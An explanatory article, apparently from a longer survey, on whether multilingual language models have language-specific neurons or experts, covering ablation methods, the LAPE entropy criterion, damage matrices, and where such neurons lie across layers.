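# Language-specific neurons and experts in multilingual language models

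## What does it mean for a language to have its own neurons or experts?

A multilingual language model handles many languages with a single set of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Command A+, an open model from the AI company Cohere, is a typical recent example. Its public description, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, lists 48 training languages, including English, Arabic, Maltese and Telugu. Training adjusts the weights to predict the text that comes next, whatever its language. Researchers have asked whether small parts of the network even so come to specialise in particular languages, such as Arabic. The candidates are neurons, the smallest units of computation in these models, and experts, the much larger blocks into which some newer models divide their layers.

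### Tokens, layers and neurons

A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Barolo (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens in *From Tokens To Agents*, an introduction for researchers in other fields. The chunks reflect what was frequent in the training data, so a common English word is often a single token, while expressing the same meaning in other languages tends to take more tokens.

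Each token enters the model as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this path as a "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block computes something from the current state of the stream and adds the result back in. The stream is only a running sum, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every token that might come next.

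Neurons sit inside the feed-forward block. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, the block multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, which gives a longer list of numbers, and puts each number through a simple non-linear function. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron for that token. A second matrix holds one fixed output vector per neuron, and the block adds these vectors up, each scaled by its neuron's activation:

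output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ

Here n is an activation and w an output vector. A neuron therefore detects some pattern in the stream and makes a fixed contribution when that pattern appears. Setting its activation to zero removes that contribution. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a small model.

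Studies measure a neuron's activity in different ways, which makes their results harder to compare. Most recent models use a gated block, in which a neuron's final value is the product of two numbers, and only one of these, the gate, has gone through the non-linear function. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active on a token when its gate value is above zero. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, use the average absolute value of the whole product. Both are reasonable measures of how active a neuron is, but they may rank neurons differently.

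### Experts and routers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward block of a layer with many parallel ones, the experts, and adds a small component called a router. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, give the standard recipe. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of its own and obtains one score per expert. It keeps the few highest scores, and only those experts run. Their outputs go back into the stream as a weighted sum, with weights that come from the scores:

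output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … , summed over the chosen experts only

In this formula, x is the token's vector, E(x) is an expert's output, and g is the weight given to that output. Command A+ has 128 experts and uses 8 of them for each token, plus a shared expert that every token passes through. About 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters are active for a given token. The routers in different layers choose experts separately, and neighbouring tokens in a sentence can go to quite different experts.

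Despite its name, an expert need not specialise in a subject such as law or a language such as Arabic. It is a whole feed-forward block with its own neurons, so it can perform many unrelated functions. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains that, without intervention, training tends to concentrate on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers therefore add "load balancing", which pushes the router to use the experts more evenly, regardless of subject matter. Some of what looks like specialisation may be a by-product of that pressure.

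Because eight experts handle each token, researchers usually study experts in groups. An expert family is a group that a model uses unusually often for one language or skill. For example, *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) uses families of 16 and leaves out the shared expert because it processes every token by design.

### What "an Arabic neuron" could mean

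The phrase covers several different claims, and evidence for one often does duty for another.

The weakest sense is preference, where a unit responds more to Arabic, for example, than to other languages. A neuron fires more often or more strongly on Arabic text, or the router sends an expert more Arabic tokens. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model built around Tamil, uses a typical criterion. The developers run a fixed collection of passages through the model and find the 20 tokens on which a neuron activates most strongly. If at least 16 are in Tamil-script passages, the neuron counts as Tamil-script selective. They caution that this measures neither knowledge nor whether the neuron is used exclusively for one language. Chen and colleagues call an expert "language-exclusive" when one language's share of its use, with every language weighted equally, passes a threshold.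 This is still a preference, because the router may also send the expert tokens from other languages.

Arabic is decodable from a set of units if a simple classifier trained on their activations can tell Arabic text from other text. This is easy to satisfy. Tokens in Arabic script start out with different vectors from tokens in Latin script, and the residual stream carries this difference forward from layer to layer, so one would expect traces of the language almost everywhere. Decodability shows that the units contain information about the language, but the model may not need that information to work.

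Calling a unit necessary for Arabic is a causal claim that the model gets worse at Arabic when the unit is switched off. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, define language-specific neurons this way and criticise earlier work for using activation as a proxy for necessity. A neuron may fire strongly on Arabic while its output vector barely affects any prediction, or while another neuron cancels it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes such a unit as highly active "without being causally load-bearing". A neuron that fires equally for every language may still be necessary for Arabic. Failing to find necessity is weaker evidence than finding it, because if three neurons make the same contribution, switching off any one of them changes little.

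A set of units is selective for Arabic if damaging it makes the model worse at Arabic but not, or hardly, at other languages. A neuron that handles punctuation in every language might be necessary for Arabic, but it would not be selective, because it would be just as necessary for Spanish. A set of units that is both necessary for a language and selective for it is a module, which is what most people mean when they say a language has its own neurons. *Agaram 2.5B* and several other papers call a neuron "selective" based on its activations alone. Salomone and colleagues use the word for the pattern of damage, which is the sense needed for a claim about modules.

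The last claim is sufficiency, which means that turning the unit up makes the model produce Arabic. Changing activations or routing to change what a model writes is called steering. A unit can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, a group of neurons might be needed to spell Arabic words correctly but have no effect on whether the model answers in Arabic. Successful steering also does not show that the units contain the language. They may only influence which language the model uses, while the grammar and vocabulary are stored elsewhere in the network. A much harder test would keep the chosen units, remove the rest and check whether the model could still produce any Arabic.

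Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims like these by the evidence they need. Preference and decodability are associations, so observing the model as it runs is enough to establish them. Necessity, selectivity and sufficiency concern the effects of intervening on the model. Associations can suggest where to intervene, but they cannot replace the intervention. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, make the same point about experts, arguing that how often a router picks an expert does not show whether the model needs it.

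### Switching units off

The usual intervention is ablation, also called masking, in which researchers switch off chosen units while the model runs, without changing its weights, and see what gets worse. The simplest way to ablate a neuron is to set its activation to zero, as Tang and colleagues do. But if a neuron's activation is normally far from zero in every language, setting it to zero may do harm that has little to do with the target language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore replaces the activation with the neuron's average over the other languages, which removes what is specific to the target language and keeps the rest.

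Researchers have disabled experts in two different ways. Salomone and colleagues set the router's scores for the unwanted experts to minus infinity, so the router selects the next-best experts instead. Engmann and colleagues let the router choose as usual, then remove the chosen expert's output. The first method measures how badly the substitutes perform, while the second measures how much performance drops when nothing replaces the expert. An expert with a good substitute could therefore look dispensable under the first method and important under the second.

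The standard measure of "worse" is negative log-likelihood (NLL). At each position in a test text, the model gives the true next token some probability p, and the NLL is the average of −ln p over all tokens. A token with probability one half contributes 0.69 nats and a token with probability one in a hundred contributes 4.6, so a higher NLL means the model predicts the text less well. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the NLL. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

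Adding to the loss in nats multiplies the perplexity. A rise of 1.80 nats multiplies perplexity by e^1.80, or about 6, so a model with a perplexity of 8 would now have one of about 48. A rise of 0.10 nats increases perplexity by only about 10%. Papers that report the plain difference in perplexity are harder to compare, since six extra points triple the perplexity of a model that started at 3 but add only 10% to that of a model that started at 60. Tokenization also makes comparison harder, because a rise of half a nat per token adds half a nat to a word that is a single token, but a nat and a half to a word that the vocabulary splits into three.

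Switching off thousands of neurons is bound to do some damage, whichever neurons they are. Researchers therefore ablate the same number of randomly chosen units and use the resulting harm as a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues subtract this baseline from every result. Salomone and colleagues draw about ten random sets and require the real effect to exceed their average by two standard deviations. This kind of baseline matches the number of units but not how heavily they are used. Sixteen experts chosen for heavy Arabic use will process more Arabic tokens than sixteen random ones, and that alone may account for part of any difference in harm.

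### Reading a damage matrix

An ablation's on-target effect is the harm it does to the language it was aimed at, and its off-target effect is the harm it does to anything else. A damage matrix shows both. Each row is a set of ablated units, each column is a language under test, and each cell is the rise in NLL beyond the random baseline. The two examples below use invented numbers. In the first, each set is selective for its language.

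| Ablated set | Arabic text | Spanish text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic units | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spanish units | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Chinese units | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

In the second, the function is distributed: the units matter, but they matter to every language.

| Ablated set | Arabic text | Spanish text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic units | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Spanish units | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
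| Chinese units | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The diagonal is the largest entry in every row of both tables, so a study that reported only which language was damaged most would find "Arabic units" in either model. But average damage on the diagonal is 14 times the average off it in the first table, and about 1.3 times in the second. A distributed function can also produce a table of near-zeros, if it is spread across so many units that no small set matters more than a random one.

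An average off-target effect can hide a large effect on one language. Suppose that ablating the Spanish units raises the loss by 1.2 nats on Spanish and 0.9 on Portuguese, and does nothing to ten other languages. The on-target effect is nearly 15 times the average off-target effect, which looks excellent, but the units clearly matter for Portuguese too. Salomone and colleagues therefore require the largest off-target effect to be no more than a third of the on-target one. The units in this example fail that rule, as does every row of the second table.

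The dispute over language-specific units is largely about which of the two tables real models resemble. Tang and colleagues start from an analogy with Broca's and Wernicke's areas in the brain: some regions of a model hold general knowledge, and others hold the vocabulary, grammar and idiom of particular languages, which makes those languages separable. The opposing view is that there are only graded preferences within machinery that all languages share. Le and Li, who do find specialised neurons, call them "language-selective but non-exclusive", and *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues against isolated modules among experts. Part of the disagreement is over where to set the threshold, since a third is only a convention and one could choose a tenth instead. The answer may also differ between languages. The Arabic experts of Command A+ passed one strict test of this kind, but this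 does not imply the same for Spanish.

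## How were language-specific neurons found, and what happens when they are switched off?

The current debate began in 2024, when Tang and colleagues identified about 1% of the neurons in several language models, sorted them by language and switched them off one language at a time. The models mostly got worse at the language whose neurons were off. Later researchers have qualified this result, but many still use Tang and colleagues' method or compare their own methods with it.

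### Smaller models before 2024

Researchers had already looked for language-specific neurons in smaller multilingual models, chiefly mBERT and XLM-R. These models are encoders, which read a whole sentence at once and learn by filling in missing words. Most of the evidence from them suggested that different languages share neurons.

Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, examined whether the same units encode grammar across 43 languages. They studied 14 grammatical categories, such as number, gender and tense. For each combination of language and category, they trained a classifier to read the category from the model's final vector for a word, and kept the 50 positions in the vector that helped most. They call these positions neurons, but they are not the feed-forward units that Tang and colleagues study. On average, two languages shared about 20% of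 their 50 positions, compared with about 7% expected for random sets of 50 from mBERT's 768 positions. In the base version of XLM-R, the overlap was statistically significant for about half of all language pairs for number, but for only 7% for mood. Languages shared fewer positions on average in the larger version, perhaps because a small model has to reuse its units. The study did not switch any positions off, so it shows only what a classifier can read from them.

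Other researchers pruned models down to subnetworks that could still do a task in one language. In *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022) removed half of mBERT's weights separately for each of 11 languages. The resulting subnetworks overlapped heavily. When retrained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, the English and French subnetworks worked for every other language tested. But no subnetwork predicted missing words in another language quite as well as that language's own subnetwork did.

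Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023), in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, built subnetworks out of attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, and traced each prediction to the training examples that influenced it most. With a language's own subnetwork, the share of these examples in that language mostly rose, by 1 to 8 percentage points. For German it went from 33% to 35%, while the English share went from 17% to 24%. Random subnetworks did not produce this rise for German, so the subnetworks were specialised, but only slightly.

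Results were also mixed for models that predict the next token. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports that languages share the neurons sensitive to grammatical agreement. The closest forerunner of the 2024 study is Bhattacharya and Bojar's *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models* (2023). They fed matching Czech and English sentences to XGLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and recorded which feed-forward neurons responded most strongly. Some neurons were among the top responders for only one language. Bhattacharya and Bojar did not ablate these neurons, and because they tested only two languages, they could not tell whether a neuron was specific to Czech or responded to Slavic languages in general.

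### From firing rates to a list of neurons

Tang and colleagues call their method language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They run 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through a model. For each language, they measure every neuron's firing rate, which is the fraction of tokens on which its activation is above zero, regardless of how large the activation is.

Suppose that a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens, 2% of Spanish, 2% of Chinese and 1% of Japanese. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.65, gives shares of 0.923, 0.031, 0.031 and 0.015. The LAPE score is the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they spread over the languages:

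LAPE = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + sₖ ln sₖ)

Here s is a language's share and k is the number of languages. The four terms are about 0.07, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.06, which add up to 0.35 nats. A neuron that fires equally often in all four languages has four shares of 0.25 and scores ln 4, or 1.39, the highest possible value. With seven languages the maximum is ln 7, or 1.95. A neuron that fires in only one language scores zero.

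Dividing by the sum discards the overall level of activity, so a neuron with rates of 0.6%, 0.02%, 0.02% and 0.01% also scores 0.35, although it hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's firing rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of the rates of all neurons in all languages. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model family from Meta, this threshold is 0.515, so a neuron has to fire on more than half of the tokens in some language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), which reuses the method, removes the neurons that fail this test before ranking the rest by entropy. The final selection is the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

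The entropy shows only that a neuron has a preference, and the floor is used to assign it to a language. A selected neuron counts as French if its French firing rate exceeds the floor, and its rate can exceed the floor in several languages. A neuron that fires on 60% of French and Spanish tokens, and on 1% of tokens in the other two languages, has an entropy of 0.78. That is well below the maximum, so the neuron may be selected, and it would then count as both French and Spanish. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that under LAPE, neurons shared by several languages still count as specific to them.

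The number of language-specific neurons is also a choice. Tang and colleagues report about 23,000 in LLaMA-2 70B because they selected 1% of its roughly 2.29 million neurons, and they could have selected 0.5% or 2%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds. Researchers can still use the method to discover how the selected neurons divide among languages, where they lie (mostly in the first and last layers) and what happens when they are switched off.

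### The effect on perplexity

The seven languages were English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. Tang and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 and the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, whose training data has a much more balanced mix of languages. They left Japanese out for BLOOM, which had no Japanese in its training data, and also ran checks on OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. In each case they set the activations of one language's neurons to zero and measured perplexity in every language, on a million tokens of Wikipedia text too recent to have been in the training data of LLaMA-2 or BLOOM.

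In LLaMA-2 7B, switching off a language's neurons mainly raised perplexity in that language, and the other models showed similar patterns. The clearest exception was Chinese and Japanese, where switching off either language's neurons also hurt performance in the other. The two sets had about a quarter of their neurons in common, which Tang and colleagues attributed to the characters shared by the two writing systems. French and Spanish were also linked. When the researchers gradually enlarged the French set, up to 10% of the model, French perplexity rose steeply and Spanish was the only other language that clearly got worse.

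They also compared LAPE with other ways of choosing the same proportion of units:

| What the method selects | Result in LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|
| Neurons with low entropy of firing rates (LAPE) | Damage mostly on the diagonal |
| Neurons with low entropy of average activation values | Damage spills over, for example from Indonesian neurons to Spanish |
| Neurons that fire on over 95% of a language's tokens | No clear pattern by language |
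| Weights whose change during single-language training sets one or two languages apart | No clear pattern by language |

The 95% rule fails because it doesn't compare languages, and a neuron that fires on nearly every French token may well do so in every other language. The comparison with average activations is more informative because that method also uses entropy, but calculates it from how strongly a neuron fires instead of how often. Frequency was the better guide to which neurons were language-specific.

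However, perplexity differences exaggerate the diagonal of a heat map, where each language is tested with its own neurons switched off, and so make the damage look more language-specific than it is. Suppose every language starts at a perplexity of 5, and an ablation raises the loss by 2 nats on the target language and by 0.5 nats on a neighbouring one. The target's increase in loss is 4 times as large as the neighbour's, but its increase in perplexity is nearly 10 times as large, at about 32 points compared with 3.

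A later replication that measured the effect in nats suggests that this was not the main reason for the pattern. For the same seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that ablating LAPE's neurons raised NLL about 23 times as much on the target language as on the others, on average. The two experiments are not identical, because this one replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. The paper's own method reached a ratio of 274. LAPE therefore finds neurons that mainly affect text prediction in their own language, but its list also includes many that have little effect. About 3,600 of its 4,600 neurons were not on the new method's list, and ablating those gave a ratio of only about 5.

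### The effect on written answers

The same neurons look much less selective when the model has to write. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 translate a set of general questions, excluding mathematics and programming, and then put the translations to LLaMA-2 70B. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The top row of the table below gives the intact model's grades, and the other rows give the drop from those grades, calculated from the original table. A negative number means the answers improved.

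| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (grade) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Chinese | **1.84** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | **1.69** | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | **1.50** | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
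| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | **0.96** | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | **1.32** | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | **1.02** |

In half of the rows, switching off one language's neurons lowered another language's grade the most. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade (from 4.19 to 2.57) more than the Spanish grade (from 3.51 to 2.01). Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the French and Spanish grades slightly more than the Vietnamese grade, and switching off the Japanese neurons lowered the Chinese grade slightly more than the Japanese grade.

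Some of these margins are too small to mean much. Random ablation moved the grades by up to 0.26, and the gap between French and Spanish in the Spanish row is only 0.12. The languages also start from different grades. As a proportion of its original grade, Spanish lost more than French in that row (43% against 39%). The same correction makes Japanese the language that lost most in the Japanese row, but Vietnamese still did not lose most in its own. Comparing grades within a column avoids this problem because each column follows a single language. The sets do differ in the way the study claims, since every language received its lowest grade when its own neurons were off, although French scored almost as low with the Spanish neurons off (2.57) as with its own off (2.50).

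The damage to other languages is still far from negligible. The average drop is 1.39 points for the targeted language and 0.63 for the others, a ratio of 2.2. Every language would fail the one-third rule of Salomone and colleagues, Chinese only narrowly.

One possible reason writing suffers more widely than prediction is that a perplexity test gives the model the correct preceding text at every step, whereas a model that writes has to continue from its own mistakes. Slight damage to French might barely affect the next token but spoil a whole answer. The grades also don't separate answering in the wrong language from bad grammar or poor content, and even the intact model answered only 40% of the Indonesian questions in Indonesian. The table has no row or column for English, the language the model knows best.

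### Language or script?

Switching off one language's neurons tends to affect other languages more when they share its writing system. French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian use the Latin alphabet, while Chinese and Japanese share characters. The average off-target drop is 0.87 points when the two languages belong to the same group and 0.42 when they belong to different groups. Vietnamese and Indonesian are unrelated to French and Spanish, so shared ancestry cannot explain all of this difference, although six languages are too few to establish its cause.

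An example answer in the study supports this. The question, in Simplified Chinese, asked the model to describe the view and its feelings as a climber on the summit of Everest. With the Chinese neurons switched off, LLaMA-2 70B replied largely in Traditional characters, added a sentence in English and spelled part of the mountain's name in Latin letters. Tang and colleagues rightly present this as a severe loss of ability in Simplified Chinese, but the reply stayed on topic and its Chinese sentences were still grammatical. In this one answer, the model seems to have lost control over the script more than knowledge of Chinese.

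Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this possibility by applying LAPE to the same sentences in their native script and in Latin transliteration, using Llama and Gemma models. For Hindi, the two lists of selected neurons had almost nothing in common, although they should have been much the same if the neurons tracked the language. Across the languages, the overlap was typically below 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical lists, and the transliterated text shared almost no neurons with English either. Shuffling the word order changed the lists much less. The neurons that LAPE finds therefore seem to respond mainly to a language's written form and only weakly to its syntax.

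### Why so few neurons for English?

The roughly 23,000 neurons selected in LLaMA-2 70B divide very unevenly between English and the rest:

| Language | Neurons | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| English | 836 | 89.70% |
| Chinese | 5,153 | 0.13% |
| French | 6,082 | 0.16% |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 0.13% |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 0.08% |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 0.03% |
| Japanese | 5,216 | 0.10% |

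The per-language counts add up to 34,527, or about one and a half languages per neuron. If no neuron belonged to more than two languages, about half of them would have to be shared. This much sharing fits poorly with the study's remark that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in a single language. The counts published for LLaMA-2 7B average about 1.4 languages per neuron, so by this measure neurons are shared slightly more in the larger model.

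Tang and colleagues speculate that English has few neurons of its own because it dominates the training data. The neuron counts in BLOOM partly support this. English makes up a third of BLOOM's training data and has about 450 language-specific neurons, while Indonesian makes up 1.4% and has about 2,800. But Vietnamese makes up 3% and has only about 550, so a language's share of the training data cannot fully explain its neuron count.

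The way LAPE selects neurons offers another explanation. If a model trained mostly on English also uses its English neurons to process other languages, those neurons fire for all of them, score high on entropy and are excluded. LAPE could then identify very few English-specific neurons even if English depends on many.

LAPE also treats neurons with negative activations as inactive. But the activation function in the Llama models lets small negative values through, so these neurons still contribute to the residual stream. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language, including negative values. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons this method selects have a negative average activation on English text, so LAPE cannot identify them. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the 61 neurons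 that LAPE assigned to English did no measurable damage, while removing the English neurons selected by the newer method raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats. The small English count in the 2024 study is therefore poor evidence that English has no language-specific neurons.

The newer method classifies 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese as shared between several languages, most often Chinese and Japanese. Removing the 232 neurons in the Chinese-Japanese group raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese, whereas removing the neurons assigned to Chinese alone made almost no difference.

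In an audit of 17 models, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports language-specific structure that ablation can locate. However, the direction of the asymmetry between languages reversed when the neurons were ranked in a different way.

### Seven languages and one criterion

Tang and colleagues showed that neurons chosen only for how often they fire can have a causal effect mainly on one language. Later work built on their study, including attempts to steer a model's output language by turning the neurons up or down. But the ablations removed hundreds or thousands of neurons at a time, so a group whose removal had the expected effect may include many neurons that contribute nothing. Any neurons that are necessary for a language but fire equally often in all seven languages were not tested. Le and Li later found that removing the neurons LAPE selected barely changed LLaMA-2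 7B's scores on multiple-choice benchmarks.

A LAPE score also depends on which languages are in the sample. A neuron that fires for French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian would look fairly general in a study of those four, but highly specific to French in a study of French, Chinese and Japanese. The original study could not separate a French or Spanish neuron from one for Romance languages in general, because French and Spanish were the only Romance languages among its seven. It included neither Arabic nor any other language in the Arabic script. To show that a neuron is specific to Arabic, researchers would have to measure it on Arabic and on languages such as Persian and Urdu, which use the same script but belong to a different family.

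## Where in the network do these neurons lie, and what do they do there?

In many models, language-specific neurons cluster in the first and last layers. Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 of these neurons in the second layer of the 80-layer LLaMA-2 70B, about 100 per layer from layer 5 to layer 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers. The usual explanation is that early layers map the words of each language into a shared space, middle layers work in that space, and late layers turn the result into the words of one language.

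### The shape of the curve

Tang and colleagues describe the distribution as a skewed "U". The table below shows how skewed it is by adding up their counts for individual layers, counting a neuron once for each language it belongs to.

| Layers of LLaMA-2 70B | Language-specific neurons | Share of total | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 8,200 | 24% | 2,060 |
| 5–47 | 4,300 | 12% | 100 |
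| 48–76 | 15,400 | 45% | 530 |
| 77–80 | 6,600 | 19% | 1,650 |

The stretch of layers with few neurons ends shortly after the halfway point, and nearly half of the neurons lie between there and the last four layers. Their number reaches a local peak around layer 60, made up mostly of French, Spanish and Indonesian neurons. Layer 60 has 208 Spanish neurons and 59 Chinese ones, while the last layer has 220 Spanish and 484 Chinese.

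Some models lack the cluster in the early layers. In the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, the first ten of 30 layers together contain ten language-specific neurons, while the last five contain about 90% of the total. The method may partly explain this, because LAPE applies the same minimum firing rate to every layer. If BLOOM's early neurons rarely fire, few can qualify.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 also have most of their language-specific neurons in later layers. Armstrong and colleagues found the same pattern in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. They suggest that this training absorbs the early mapping of each language into the shared representation. But BLOOM shows the pattern without instruction tuning, so something else must be able to produce it.

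### Evidence for a shared middle

Tang and colleagues based their explanation on how similarly a model represents translations of the same text. They ran translated questions through LLaMA-2 70B, computed one vector per text at each layer, and compared the vectors across languages. Similarity rose quickly in the first layers, peaked, and then gradually fell. This is roughly the opposite of the neuron curve, which fits the idea that the neurons at both ends convert between languages and a shared space, but a correlation between two curves doesn't show that they do.

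*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye et al., 2025) found a similar pattern using different units. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks from a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, much as LAPE scores neurons. In 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters, entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The pattern held whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training data.

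The pattern also held in a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, where entropy peaked in layers 5 and 6. Sharing across languages in the middle layers therefore doesn't depend on one language dominating the training data. It may depend on depth, since models with only four layers didn't show the pattern.

The transcoders also give some idea of what the early layers do. Arabic words often split into small fragments, even with a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of all five languages. The first few layers had to reassemble the words before later layers could work with their meaning.

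### Is the shared space English?

The idea that the middle layers work in something like English goes back to Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They used the "logit lens", which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. Their prompts had one obvious continuation. For example, a prompt might give four French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* without one. The final layer correctly gave the Chinese word for flower, but intermediate layers gave the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

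In LLaMA-2 70B, the translations into Chinese went through three phases:

- **Layers 1–40:** The logit lens showed almost nothing. Probability was spread nearly evenly over the vocabulary, with an entropy of 14 bits out of a possible 15.
- **Layers 41–70:** Entropy fell to 1–2 bits, and the English version of the right word was the most probable.
- **Layers 71–80:** The Chinese word took over.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because English dominates the training data. They did not conclude that the model translates everything into English. Much of the vector in these layers points in directions that have little effect on token probabilities, so the logit lens cannot detect what that part contains. The neuron counts for the same model fit this proposal better than literal translation. The hump of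 French, Spanish and Indonesian neurons around layer 60 falls within the "English" phase, so these layers still respond differently to different languages.

Later work shows that the preference for English depends on the training data. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* notes that Swallow, a version of LLaMA-2 adapted to Japanese, and the Japanese model LLM-jp default to their dominant training language instead. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared models on translations between languages other than English. English was a strong competitor in LLaMA-2, a weaker one in the more multilingual Aya-23, and weaker still in Apertus.

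The amount of English also depends on how one measures it. Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with a method that groups a layer's vectors into one cluster per language and finds which cluster a new vector most resembles. On the same vectors, the cluster method gave much less weight to English, especially between halfway and three quarters of the way through the model. The two methods often disagreed about the dominant language, and continued to do so throughout training in the two models the researchers followed. There is no independent way to establish a model's internal language, so the study cannot show which method is right. Instruction tuning made little difference to the amount of English measured by either method.

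### Switching off one stage at a time

These measurements describe the middle layers but don't show what the neurons there contribute. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, tested the stages by ablation. In their version, a model first understands a query by converting it into English. It then solves the task, using attention to reason in English and feed-forward blocks to supply knowledge from many languages. Finally, it answers in the original language.

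Their method, Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection, measures how much a layer's output changes when a neuron is missing:

importance of N = ‖ layer output without N − layer output ‖

The double bars mean the length of the difference vector. "Neuron" here means any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention blocks, which is broader than its meaning in the rest of this field. For a feed-forward neuron and a single token, the formula reduces to the size of the activation times the length of the neuron's output vector. A program can therefore score all the neurons in a block at once, without removing them one by one, which is what "parallel" refers to. For attention, the method estimates how much the attention weights would change if a neuron were removed. The method needs only ordinary text in each language, with no questions or correct answers.

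A neuron counts as French if its importance exceeds a threshold on every French document. Like the 95% rule that Tang and colleagues tested, this criterion does not compare languages, so it could also select general-purpose neurons. However, Zhao and colleagues report limited overlap between the English neurons and those of other languages.

Switching off the language-specific neurons, about 0.13% of the total, in two 7-billion-parameter chat models cut their scores for summarising news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian to almost zero. Vicuna's average score, based on word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral's fell from 25.8 to 0.21. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The language-specific neurons are therefore necessary for writing summaries, but the random baseline is weak because the method selects neurons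 for their large effect on a layer's output.

The next experiments compared English with five other languages while switching off neurons in only some layers. These are the changes in Mistral's scores:

| Task | Language-specific neurons switched off | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Understanding layers | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Reading comprehension | Task-solving layers | −3.9 | −8.7 |
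| Reading comprehension | Generation layers | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics | Task-solving layers | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Mathematics | Everything except task-solving attention | +0.2 | −8.0 |
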